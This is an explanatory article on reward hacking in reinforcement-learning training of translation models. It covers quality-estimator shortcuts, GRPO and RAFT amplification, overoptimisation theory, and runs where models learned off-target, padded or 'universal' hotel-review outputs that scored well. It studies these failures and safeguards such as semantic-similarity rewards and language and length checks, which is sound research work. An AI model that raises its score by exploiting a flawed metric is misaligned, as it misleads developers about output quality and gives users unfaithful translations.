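# Reward hacking toward fluent but unfaithful translations, and semantic similarity as a safeguard

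## Quality scores, sentence similarity and reward training in translation

Machine translation systems learn mainly from source sentences paired with human translations. Researchers can train such a system further by reinforcement learning. The system produces several translations of a sentence, a scoring model scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring translations more likely. Some scoring models need no human translation, so any text in the source language can serve as training material. But scoring models are imperfect, and a system trained against one for long enough may produce fluent translations that score highly but do not preserve the source's meaning. A common safeguard is to add a second reward that measures how close the translation is in meaning to the source.

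### Adequacy and fluency

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, has among its examples the Portuguese sentence "A melhor comida do mundo é a portuguesa." Here are three possible English versions:

- "The best food of the world is the Portuguese" keeps the meaning and is clumsy English.
- "The best food in the world is Portuguese" keeps the meaning and is natural English.
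- "The worst food in the world is Portuguese" is equally natural, and wrong.

Adequacy, or faithfulness, is how closely a translation matches the source's meaning, with nothing added, lost or changed. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the translation is in the target language. A reader who knows only English can judge the fluency of all three versions but can't tell that "worst" is a mistake.

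Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found that the relationship between accuracy (their word for adequacy) and fluency depends on which translations are compared. Across a large collection of machine translations, human ratings of the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.39. Among different translations of the same source sentence, most of the correlations were negative. For "I issued you a refund of the book", the German version with full marks for fluency, 25 out of 25, got 23 for accuracy because its verb means "gave". The version with full marks for accuracy used a tense that belongs to formal writing, and got 23 for fluency. These are small differences between acceptable translations, but they matter because reinforcement learning also chooses among translations of one source, where higher fluency tends to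 accompany lower accuracy.

### Scores with and without a reference

The older way to score a translation automatically is to compare it with a reference translation written by a person. BLEU, spBLEU and chrF++ count shared words or characters, while COMET-22 and BLEURT are neural networks trained to make the comparison. Word-overlap measures often track human judgement poorly because a sentence has many good translations and the reference is only one of them. *Bridging the Gap* adds that agreement with human judgement gets worse when models are trained to raise such a measure.

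A more basic difficulty for training is that a reference-based metric works only on text that somebody has already translated, and many languages have little such text. One experiment in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) used 10,000 English news sentences and no text in the target languages. Without a reference, the score has to come from the source and the translation alone, and a model that produces such a score is called a quality estimator (QE).

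COMET-Kiwi, a widely known estimator described in *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), joins the source and the translation into one sequence and feeds it to a multilingual encoder, a network already trained on text in many languages. The encoder turns each word piece into a vector, a list of numbers, that depends on all the other pieces in both sentences. The model combines the vectors from the encoder's layers, takes the combined vector for a marker at the start of the sequence, and passes it through a small two-layer network that outputs one number, ŷ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ½(y − ŷ)², where y is a human rating of the translation.

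The ratings come in two main forms. In direct assessment, people rate a translation on a continuous scale. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error with its type and severity. "Worst" in the Portuguese example counts as a major accuracy error. COMET-Kiwi was first trained on 657,000 translations rated by direct assessment, covering 24 language pairs, from the 2017 to 2019 rounds of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Its input at that stage also included reference translations. Training then continued on rated pairs of source and translation, without references.

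In the 2022 competition, COMETKIWI's average rank correlation with human direct assessments was 0.572, the best of any multilingual entry. In the team's own tests, the correlation varied widely by language pair, between 0.38 for English to Japanese and 0.87 for Romanian to English. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) improved on the 2022 model by up to 10 correlation points in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*.

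A direct assessment combines adequacy and fluency into one number, so an estimator trained on such ratings learns whatever relative weight the raters gave them. Minimizing squared error also doesn't require the estimator to check the translation against the source, because any pattern that predicts the rating lowers the error. Inaccurate translations in the rated data also tend to be less fluent, so an estimator could predict ratings to some extent from fluency alone.

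### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

A sentence embedding is a single vector that stands for a whole sentence. A cross-lingual encoder places sentences from different languages in one shared space, where sentences with similar meanings should lie close together whatever their language. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

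The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

*Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced LaBSE, the encoder that recurs in this literature. It covers 109 languages and was trained on translation pairs to rank the true translation of a sentence above other sentences. A semantic-similarity reward for translation is the cosine between the source's vector and the translation's, which equals their dot product because LaBSE's vectors all have length 1.

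The quality estimator COMET-Kiwi processes the source and translation together, so it can in principle match individual words. LaBSE encodes each sentence separately as a vector of 768 numbers, and only these vectors are compared. If the translation loses a detail that has little effect on the vector, the cosine similarity will hardly change. However, LaBSE's training objective uses no ratings that fluency could influence.

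### One round of training

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model to solve mathematics problems. In translation, one round of GRPO works as follows.

1. Sample. The model draws several different translations of one source sentence, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Score. The reward model gives each translation i a reward rᵢ.
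3. Compare. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which expresses how the translation did relative to its group.
4. Update. Training raises the probability of translations with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

The advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Older methods trained a second network to predict what reward to expect, and GRPO saves that cost by using the group average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt, because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with its peers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

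Suppose the group holds only two of the English versions above, and a flawed score gives the clumsy faithful one a reward of 0.70 and the fluent wrong one 0.80. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1, and the update makes "worst" more likely. Rewards of 0.749 and 0.751 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the gap. (Garcia-Estrada and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator so that near-ties do not amplify noise.) If the group also contains the good translation, with a reward of 0.90, the wrong one's reward equals the mean and its advantage is zero, while the clumsy faithful one's advantage is still negative. Every word of a translation gets the same advantage, so the update cannot single out the wrong word.

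GRPO usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from a fixed reference model, normally the one that training started from. For translations y that the trained model π produces from a source x, the divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and a coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages outputs that are very improbable under the reference model, including many translations that game the reward. But it does not measure meaning, so an unfaithful sentence that was already likely under the reference model receives almost no penalty.

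Older studies often use simpler schemes. RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), samples several outputs for each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on the kept outputs, and repeats. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies RAFT to translation with eight candidates per sentence, so a bad translation becomes a training example if it gets the highest reward of the eight.

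Shen, Cheng and colleagues brought minimum risk training to neural systems in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015). The method samples candidate translations, gives each a loss Δ by comparing it with a reference, and minimises the expected loss, Σ P(y|x) Δ(y, reference). This shifts probability towards candidates with a low loss. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses the same formula and computes the loss with learned metrics.

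### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

All these schemes raise a measurable score in the hope that translation quality will rise with it. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting flaws in how it is measured, without doing the intended task better. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the reward still rises but true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in much the same way. Hacking can show up in a single output, but over-optimisation occurs over a whole training run, and detecting it requires a second, more trustworthy measure.

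The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists several mechanisms behind it, of which the regressional and extremal kinds matter most here. The regressional kind occurs because, if the score equals true quality plus random error, picking the highest scores partly selects for errors that happened to raise the score. The extremal kind occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the score no longer correlates with quality.

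Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that under well-behaved noise, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. If quality and error have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality.

Gao and colleagues did find a decline. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the imitations. The true score first rose and then fell. In the reinforcement learning runs it followed the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants. Larger imitation models, and more data to train them on, gave better true scores. A KL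 penalty worked like stopping early. It did not improve the true score attainable at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Because the true score came from a model and the task was following instructions, for translation I would carry over the shape of the curve but not the constants.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, so we can't expect a translation score to be immune to reward hacking.

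*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more usable definition of reward hacking. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base model, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base model's. A quality estimator that agrees with human raters on ordinary machine translations meets the first condition, but its correlation of 0.57 was measured on those translations and may not hold for the ones that training produces. The paper also proves that staying close enough to the base model guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a better-correlated proxy allows the model to move further from the base. The theory favours chi-squared divergence over KL as the measure of distance.

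### Four kinds of failure

Reports of gamed translation rewards often put quite different outputs under one name. The Portuguese sentence can illustrate four of them.

| Failure | Example | Simple check that may catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but unfaithful text | "The worst food in the world is Portuguese." | None |
| Off-target output | "La mejor comida del mundo es la portuguesa." (Spanish) | Language identification |
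| Over- or under-translation | "The best food in the world is Portuguese, and Lisbon has the finest restaurants." / "The best food." | Length ratio, if the change is large |
| Degenerate repetition | "The best food in the world in the world in the world" | Length ratio or a count of repeated phrases |

Fluent but unfaithful text is in the right language and has a plausible length, but its meaning is wrong. The extreme case is the detached hallucination, whose content has little or no support in the source. Off-target output is in a language other than the one requested, and includes untranslated copies of the source. Over-translation adds material and under-translation omits it, though the rest may be accurate. In degenerate repetition, the model keeps repeating a word or phrase. These categories can overlap; for example, an invented clause is both an addition and unfaithful.

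He and colleagues count repetition as a length error and source copying as an off-target error, which makes both convenient to filter automatically. They acknowledge that hallucinations are hard to identify, so a low rate of length and off-target errors does not establish how many fluent but unfaithful translations remain.

A similarity reward targets meaning, which length and language checks do not measure, but it relies on a shared cross-lingual space designed to represent meaning regardless of language. The Spanish sentence in the table should therefore lie close to the Portuguese one. A verbatim copy of the source has the same vector as the source, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1 and the copy earns the highest possible reward.

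## Tests of what quality estimators overlook

An estimator's correlation with human ratings does not show which features of the text determine its scores. Researchers test this by hiding or changing part of the input and measuring how the scores change, without training a translation model against the estimator.

### Hiding one of the two texts

Faithfulness is a relation between a source and its translation, so an estimator that measures it should do much worse with only one of them. Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) tested this in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* They used the multilingual BERT encoder to build some estimators that learned from both source and translation, and others that learned from only one. The estimators predicted the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), roughly the share of a translation that a human editor had to change. On five of eight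 test sets, estimators that received only the translation reached at least 90% of the full estimator's correlation with HTER. For English to German in the 2019 WMT data, the translation-only estimator reached 90.5% and the source-only estimator 94.6%.

The data were part of the reason. The English–German sentences came from an IT manual full of "click" and "go to" instructions, and about 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark. More than 70% of those needed little or no editing, so the presence of a quotation mark was a useful predictor of quality. HTER also understates some errors of meaning. One Chinese translation turned a figurehead into a statue. Correcting this takes a single edit, but annotators gave the translation only 24 points out of 100. Sun and colleagues therefore released a new dataset of Wikipedia translations with direct assessments, hoping to reduce the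 problem.

*Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) tested how much MonoTransQuest, the best sentence-level estimator in the 2020 WMT competition, relies on both the source and the translation. The paper trained the estimator on both texts and hid one of them only at test time. For English to German, the estimator's correlation with the quality ratings was 0.37 with both texts and 0.42 with the translation alone. For English to Chinese, it was 0.42 with both and 0.37 with the translation alone. For Romanian to English, it was 0.85 with both and dropped clearly when either was missing. The Romanian data contain many hallucinations and other fluent translations that are plainly wrong, and an estimator can recognise these only by comparing the two texts.

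Zouhar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) report a similar result in *Poor Man's Quality Estimation*, but it should be read with more caution. Their small recurrent network predicted sentence-BLEU (BLEU for a single sentence) rather than human ratings. Its correlation with the true value was 55.5% from the translation alone, 55.3% from the source alone and 56.5% from both, so adding the second text barely helped. But the same kind of network reached only 61.5% when given the translation and the reference, which together determine sentence-BLEU completely. It was therefore a weak learner, and larger estimators may compare source and translation better.

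An estimator that predicts translation quality well from the source alone is not necessarily defective, since some sentences are harder to translate than others. In *PreQuEL*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022) predicted ratings of Estonian–English translations from the source alone with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for an estimator given both texts. They argue that, because all the translations came from one system, a good enough predictor could in principle simulate that system. They agree that an estimator should not ignore part of its input, and recommend test data from several systems, with some translations of unrelated sentences mixed in.

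Source-only and translation-only shortcuts in a quality estimator affect reinforcement learning differently. Suppose the estimator's score were a(x) + b(y), where a(x) reflects how easy the source x is and b(y) how fluent the translation y is. All translations in a GRPO group share one source, so a(x) cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. The advantage then depends only on b(y), and the update favours the most fluent translation regardless of its meaning.

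The 2024 WMT metrics competition included "sentinel" metrics, which learned from human ratings but received only one text, such as the source or the translation. According to *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), the translation-only sentinel ranked between 6th and 16th, depending on the measure of agreement with the raters. The source-only sentinel, which gives every translation of a sentence the same score, got exactly zero on two of the four measures.

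### Exchanging the sources

In *Improving Translation Quality Estimation with Bias Mitigation*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an estimator on translations with mismatched sources. They sorted English–German test pairs by human rating, then swapped sources between every two neighbouring pairs and left the translations and ratings in place, so every translation was now wrong. A sound estimator would have given them all very low scores, with little relation to the original ratings. The actual scores correlated with those ratings at 0.49, compared with 0.37 for the intact pairs.

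The design of the test helps explain this odd increase. Each new source came from a pair with nearly the same rating, so it was probably about as difficult as the one it replaced. An estimator that relied on difficulty and fluency could therefore perform as well as before. In another test, Huang and colleagues replaced the machine translations with human-corrected versions, which were all good, and the scores still correlated strongly with the original ratings.

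### Why the shortcut works in training

The ratings are of outputs from competent translation systems, which rarely produce fluent text unrelated to the source. Overrating such text therefore adds little to an estimator's training error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 8 points on a 100-point scale for the English–German ratings, or a variance of about 66. If one translation in a thousand is fluent but unrelated to its source, and the estimator scores each of these 50 points too high, the mean squared error rises by 0.001 × 50² = 2.5. The estimator can reduce its error much more by predicting ordinary ratings, where fluency and accuracy usually go together.

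Another reason, according to Huang and colleagues, is that the encoders learn mostly from text in one language at a time, which makes fluency easier to extract than correspondence between languages. The rated data then provide only 7,000 training examples for each language pair.

Smaller errors of meaning are common in the data, but raters often miss them. A native German speaker on Behnke's team checked 1,000 English–German test translations and found 145 that were grammatical but did not preserve the meaning. The guidelines required a score below 70 for such translations, but raters had given more than half of them a higher score, and the average was 81. An estimator that reproduced these ratings perfectly would still overrate unfaithful translations, so more ratings of the same kind would not help.

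Both teams tried to make estimators use the source. The best method in Behnke's experiments added a second training task, in which the estimator had to tell genuine Wikipedia sentence pairs from randomly shuffled ones. This is impossible without reading both sentences. For English to German, the correlation with only the translation as input fell from 0.42 to −0.08, while the correlation with both texts rose from 0.37 to 0.42. For English to Chinese, the translation-only correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.13, and the correlation with both texts fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40.

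Shuffled pairs have nothing in common, though, so this task does not require an estimator to detect one wrong word. Behnke and colleagues also tried replacing 30% of the content words while mostly keeping the grammar intact, which is closer to a fluent mistranslation but worked less well.

Huang and colleagues damaged human translations, had a language model restore them to fluent text, and trained the estimator to score each original above its restored versions. The estimator's average correlation with direct assessments over seven language pairs rose from 0.615 to 0.652. On the exchanged sources, the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.32 for English to German but stayed at about 0.45 for English to Chinese. Giving the extra task more weight eventually made the estimator less accurate on ordinary translations, because raters also judge fluency.

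### Length

The same mechanism can make scores depend on length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested COMET-Kiwi and Google's MetricX-24 QE on professional translations from English into ten languages. They treated the translations as error-free and scored the first segment of each document, then the first two together, and so on up to five. From one segment to five, scores on a 100-point scale fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 QE and 1.5 to 5.6 for COMET-Kiwi, depending on the language. A minor translation error lowers the score by 4 points on that scale.

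Zhang and colleagues traced the drop in MetricX-24 QE to its training data, which contain few long translations without errors. Larger versions of the model were no less biased when comparing short and long translations. Training the model to predict errors per unit of length reduced the drop, mainly in passages of more than three segments.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to training, because GRPO compares translations of the same source. They collected 1,759 pairs of translations, one shorter and one longer, that two professional annotators had independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased scorer would rate the shorter one higher half the time. COMET-Kiwi rated it higher in 60.4% of pairs for translation into English and 50.4% out of English. For Japanese to English the figure was 75.7%. MetricX-24 QE rated the shorter one higher in 51.9% of pairs into English and 56.4%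 out of English. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general language model that Zhang and colleagues prompted to mark errors, had the opposite bias and rated the shorter one higher only about 41% of the time.

The paired translations were equally accurate, so this does not show that estimators reward omissions. But a model could raise its COMET-Kiwi reward in some languages just by writing more concisely. Replacing the estimator with a language model as judge might reverse the bias instead of removing it.

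### Errors of known types

*Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021) proposes a more direct way to separate adequacy from fluency, using automatic edits to translations. Removing punctuation may make a sentence less fluent but should preserve its meaning. Replacing a word with its antonym, such as "best" with "worst" in "The best food in the world is Portuguese", changes the meaning and can leave the sentence fluent. If an estimator measures adequacy, its score should therefore change much more when a word is replaced with its antonym than when punctuation is removed.

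Zhang and colleagues inserted accuracy and fluency errors into English–German and English–Chinese passages. Accuracy errors affected MetricX-24 QE scores more than fluency errors did. Major errors outweighed the effect of length on the scores, while minor errors did little to change that effect. Current estimators therefore respond to conspicuous mistranslations as well as to fluency, but they may miss errors that are small or that only a close comparison with the source can reveal.

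*ACES* (2022) is a collection of challenge sets for accuracy errors in translation. Each example has a correct translation and an incorrect one with a specific error, and a metric passes if it scores the correct one higher. In some examples, the reference contains an ambiguous word, and only the source shows which reading is right. On these examples, most metrics that seemed not to use the source strongly favored one reading rather than choosing at random.

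Other examples depend on a subordinate clause that resolves an ambiguity. Restoring the clause to the source helped most reference-free metrics more than it helped any reference-based metric. The reference-free metrics thus made better use of the source.

### Newer metrics and the case against source-free evaluation

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show large differences between metrics. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) replaced the correct sources with randomly shuffled ones. COMET's scores hardly changed, and the correlation between old and new scores was at least 0.979. For MetricX, the correlation was as low as 0.42.

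*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) took 6,902 good translations from ACES in 14 translation directions and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. The table gives the average scores.

| Metric | Original input | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
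| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24 Hybrid (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

COMET's score fell by only 0.04 points when the source was unrelated to the translation. The scores of MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XXL, which was trained to detect individual errors, fell far more, so learned metrics need not be insensitive to the source. However, all three also had a reference, which COMET-Kiwi lacks, and an unrelated source is much easier to detect than one wrong word. Together with the sentinel and length results, this suggests that newer metrics still have this weakness, but to widely varying degrees.

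Gain and colleagues use these results to argue that adequacy has to be judged against the source, because a reference may resolve ambiguities that the source leaves open. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could belong to either man, but a reference may have to specify one. A translation that specifies the other man will disagree with the reference without being unfaithful. A translation can also agree with a reference that is wrong. Comparing a translation only with a reference therefore measures agreement between two texts in the target language and cannot establish adequacy.

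In an example from *Pushing the Right Buttons*, the Romanian source describes the British party UKIP as "partid de extremă dreaptă", a far-right party, but the English reference has "a right-wing party". A metric that relied on the reference could penalise "far-right", the more faithful wording.

People usually defend references because metrics that use them often agree better with human ratings. Gain and colleagues accept this, but argue that the agreement can come from comparing two texts in the same language, which is easier than comparing across languages. They cite *Lost in the Source Language* (2024), in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, judged translation systems slightly less accurately with both the source and the reference (0.876) than with the reference alone (0.891). They attribute this to a weakness in the judge and see no reason to remove the source.

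Their replacement test is limited because references are usually correct, so a mismatch with one is good evidence of an error and partly justifies a large penalty. The argument that judging adequacy requires the source does not depend on that test. It favours quality estimation in principle, but an estimator can receive the source and still make little use of it.

### From a flaw to an exploit

In all these experiments, researchers chose the texts that the estimator scored. Training reinforces only outputs that the translation model samples, so it can exploit a flaw only if the model produces a text that triggers it. If the model generates a particular unrelated sentence once in a million samples, a GRPO group of 64 has about a 0.006% chance of containing it. Shorter phrasings, small omissions and plausible wrong words are much more likely to appear, so an estimator's mild biases may matter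 more in training than its severe failures on exchanged sources.

The flawed translation must also score above its group's average, which is less likely when the group contains a good one. But a long training run generates far more translations than any challenge set contains, and some may exploit flaws in the estimator that no researcher thought to test.

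## Training runs that reward a learned score alone

Only a training run can show whether, and how far, a translation model will exploit a quality estimator's flaws. He et al. trained models in 12 settings with a quality estimator as the only reward. By the end of training, translations had improved in eight settings. In three others, they had become much worse even though the reward had kept rising.

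### Twelve settings with quality estimators

The settings combined three estimators, two translation models and two groups of language pairs. COMET-QE-DA and COMET-QE-MQM are older relatives of COMET-Kiwi. The first was trained on direct assessments, and the second was trained further on MQM ratings. UNITE-MUP can score a translation with or without a reference, and He's team used it without one. The translation models were LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model trained mainly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model that covers 200 languages. The high-resource pairs were English-German and English-Chinese, and the low-resource pairs were Ukrainian-English and Ukrainian-Czech, each in both directions.

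Each model first learned from translation pairs, 2 million for the high-resource group and 200,000 for the low-resource one. RAFT then trained it on source text alone, for 10 rounds with LLaMA-2 and 20 with NLLB. One model learned all four directions of its group together. The team used two reference-based metrics, BLEURT and COMET-22, to measure quality independently of the reward.

One of their examples shows the kind of error that an estimator can reward. The source is a Chinese heading that means "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". COMET-QE-DA scored this correct translation 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a German version, although the requested language was English. The padded version reads naturally because a list often follows such a heading, but the source contains no list.

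### How a rare error spreads

Errors like these are rare in the output of a competent model, but RAFT can make them common. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is in the wrong language, these candidates always get the highest reward, and the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix of translations it is fine-tuned on. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring of eight candidates, so wrong-language text makes up about 0.8% of the kept translations after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three, and 98% after four. In general, an initial share p grows to 1 − (1 − p)^(8ⁿ) after n rounds.

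Real training follows a similar pattern but more slowly, because each round changes the model only a little and a flawed candidate does not always win. He and colleagues tracked length errors and wrong-language outputs during training and found that both could stay rare through the early and middle rounds and then surge. A developer who checked a sample of translations halfway through might therefore see nothing wrong.

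GRPO also amplifies rare outputs. If one translation in a group of G gets a higher reward than the rest, which all tie, its advantage is √(G − 1). In a group of 64, that is about 7.9, while each of the others has an advantage of about −0.13. A single flawed translation can therefore have a large effect on the update if it gets a higher reward than a group of tied outputs.

### The collapse of NLLB on low-resource pairs

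Training NLLB on the low-resource pairs produced the most striking failures. The table gives the results with COMET-QE-DA as the reward. RAFT+ is the team's corrected method.

| Direction | COMET-22 before | COMET-22 after RAFT | BLEURT before | BLEURT after RAFT | BLEURT after RAFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
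| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

After plain RAFT, average COMET-22 was 2.4 points higher, but average BLEURT was 18 points lower. The researchers read the outputs and found severe off-target errors. The chrF scores support this finding, since they fell to about 10 in the three failing directions, which means the outputs shared very little text with the references. English to Ukrainian, translated by the same model, improved on all three metrics.

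The rise in COMET-22 came mostly from Czech to Ukrainian, where it gained 16.5 points while BLEURT lost 13.3. Although COMET-22 compares translations with a reference, it scored the failed translations higher than the earlier ones. The researchers suggest that COMET-22 and the COMET-QE estimators are similar enough that both overrate off-target text. Open metrics and estimators are also trained largely on the same WMT ratings. A second metric is therefore a poor check on the first if they share a similar design or training data.

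BLEURT also fell with the other two estimators, to 51.9 with COMET-QE-MQM and to 39.4 with UNITE-MUP. Yet LLaMA-2, trained on the same language pairs with COMET-QE-DA as the reward, improved its BLEURT score from 58.6 to 69.6. The estimator had the same flaws in both runs, so the difference must come from the translation models and what they generate. One possible reason is that NLLB, which can write in 200 languages, produced more wrong-language candidates for RAFT to select.

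These test results understate how often training went wrong, because the team reported the checkpoint that did best on separate development data. With COMET-QE-DA, the reward rose while BLEURT fell on the development data in three of the four settings. In two of those, BLEURT improved at first, so stopping training at the right moment would have preserved the gain. But finding that moment requires reference translations or human ratings, which reference-free training is meant to avoid.

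RAFT was not the only method affected. Minimum risk training with COMET-QE-MQM also raised the reward at the expense of quality.

### Rejecting outputs of the wrong length or language

RAFT+ adds two checks before selection. It rejects a candidate if language identification finds the wrong language, or if the ratio of its length to the source's is outside an allowed range. For each language pair, the range covers the most common half of the length ratios in the original translation pairs. A rejected candidate receives an infinite penalty, so it is never selected over an acceptable one.

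In the NLLB run above, this raised average BLEURT to 65.9, 6.6 points higher than before reward training. Across all 12 settings, RAFT+ improved on the starting model in 11 and on plain RAFT in 10. Professional translators also judged its translations at least as good as the starting model's in most comparisons. The reward rose much more slowly than under plain RAFT, and in one setting it fell while BLEURT rose. So part of plain RAFT's reward gain must have come from the errors that the checks exclude.

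About half of the original training translations would fail the length check, many of them presumably good. Neither check catches hallucinations, and He and colleagues warn that these might still cause over-optimisation. They suspect that this happened to NLLB on the high-resource pairs with UNITE-MUP, where BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 61.0 under RAFT and to 60.5 under RAFT+, but they don't show outputs that would confirm this. They also warn that language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text.

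Such checks are still necessary with more recent estimators and training methods. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mending the Holes* that training on a quality estimator alone can produce a model that just repeats the source, and *PEGRL* (2026) still penalizes excessively long output.

### A run that did not collapse

In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) also used a COMET-QE estimator as the only reward. Their models, which translated English to German and English to French, remained stable. They trained T5-Large, an encoder-decoder model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change the model. Their best setup first used COMET-QE to select the cleanest few hundred thousand training pairs.

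On the larger English–German dataset, reward training after this selection raised BLEU from 35.5 to 36.0 and COMET-22 from 85.5 to 86.7. For English to French, BLEU rose from 35.6 to 36.3. BLEURT stayed at 75.9 for German and 68.1 for French, while COMET-QE, the reward, rose by 2.7 and 4.2 points. The reward therefore rose more than the independent measures of quality, but none of those measures fell.

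Several choices may have protected these runs. During training, the model produced translations by beam search, which looks for highly probable sentences, rather than by random sampling, so rare errors had little chance to earn a reward. Each experiment also had only one target language, which makes confusion between languages less likely than in a model trained on four directions. Ramos's team did not test these choices separately, but found that results were generally better with the selected data. Their runs show that a quality estimator does not always ruin a model when it is the only reward.

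### One hotel review for unrelated sentences

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* shows that training against a metric can produce fluent but unrelated output even when the metric compares each translation with a reference. The researchers first trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then fine-tuned the models by minimum risk training against one metric at a time, using beam search to generate 12 candidates for each source sentence.

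Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had begun to translate many different sentences as the same German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and helpful staff twice in slightly different words. The two most frequent versions, which differ only in one capital letter, appeared 689 and 386 times, making up 35.8% of the output for the 3,003-sentence test set.

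The paper calls such a text a universal translation, because it scores well against any reference. The hotel review got 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." In He's tests, which used the same version of BLEURT, the winning systems of the 2022 WMT competition averaged 0.73 on the high-resource pairs.

The paper suggests that the cause lies in the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable." A model trained on many such sentences can produce them easily, even when the source is about something else. If the metric gives them a high score, training makes them even more likely. BLEURT's training data come partly from translation corpora, and the paper gives this as a possible reason that BLEURT does not penalize the same sentences.

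This explanation rests on a resemblance between the reviews and the output. The paper includes no training run without the reviews and no direct test of where BLEURT's tolerance comes from. Training on BLEURT with a different corpus also caused a severe decline in English-to-Chinese translation.

A second metric, BARTScore, judges a text by the probability that the language model BART assigns to it. Training on it failed in a different way, producing long strings of "Mallorca!" in German-to-English translation. The two most common strings made up 278 of the 3,003 outputs. The paper suggests that a metric built on probability favours text that is easy to generate.

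Training on COMET or on UniTE, another learned metric, caused no such collapse. Even training on a version of UniTE that received only the translation and the reference did not cause it, so access to the source cannot explain the difference. BLEU did fall by 15% to 39% in these English–German runs. This may be because good translations were worded differently from the reference, but some loss of accuracy cannot be ruled out from the scores alone.

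### Why direction may matter

The BLEURT collapse occurred only when the model translated out of English. When it translated into English, the other metrics stayed steady or improved. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) had earlier reported a consistent result from training on BLEURT to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. BLEURT rose by 11% to 80% without any collapse. Human judges who compared the outputs with references found that the new translations left out less of the meaning.

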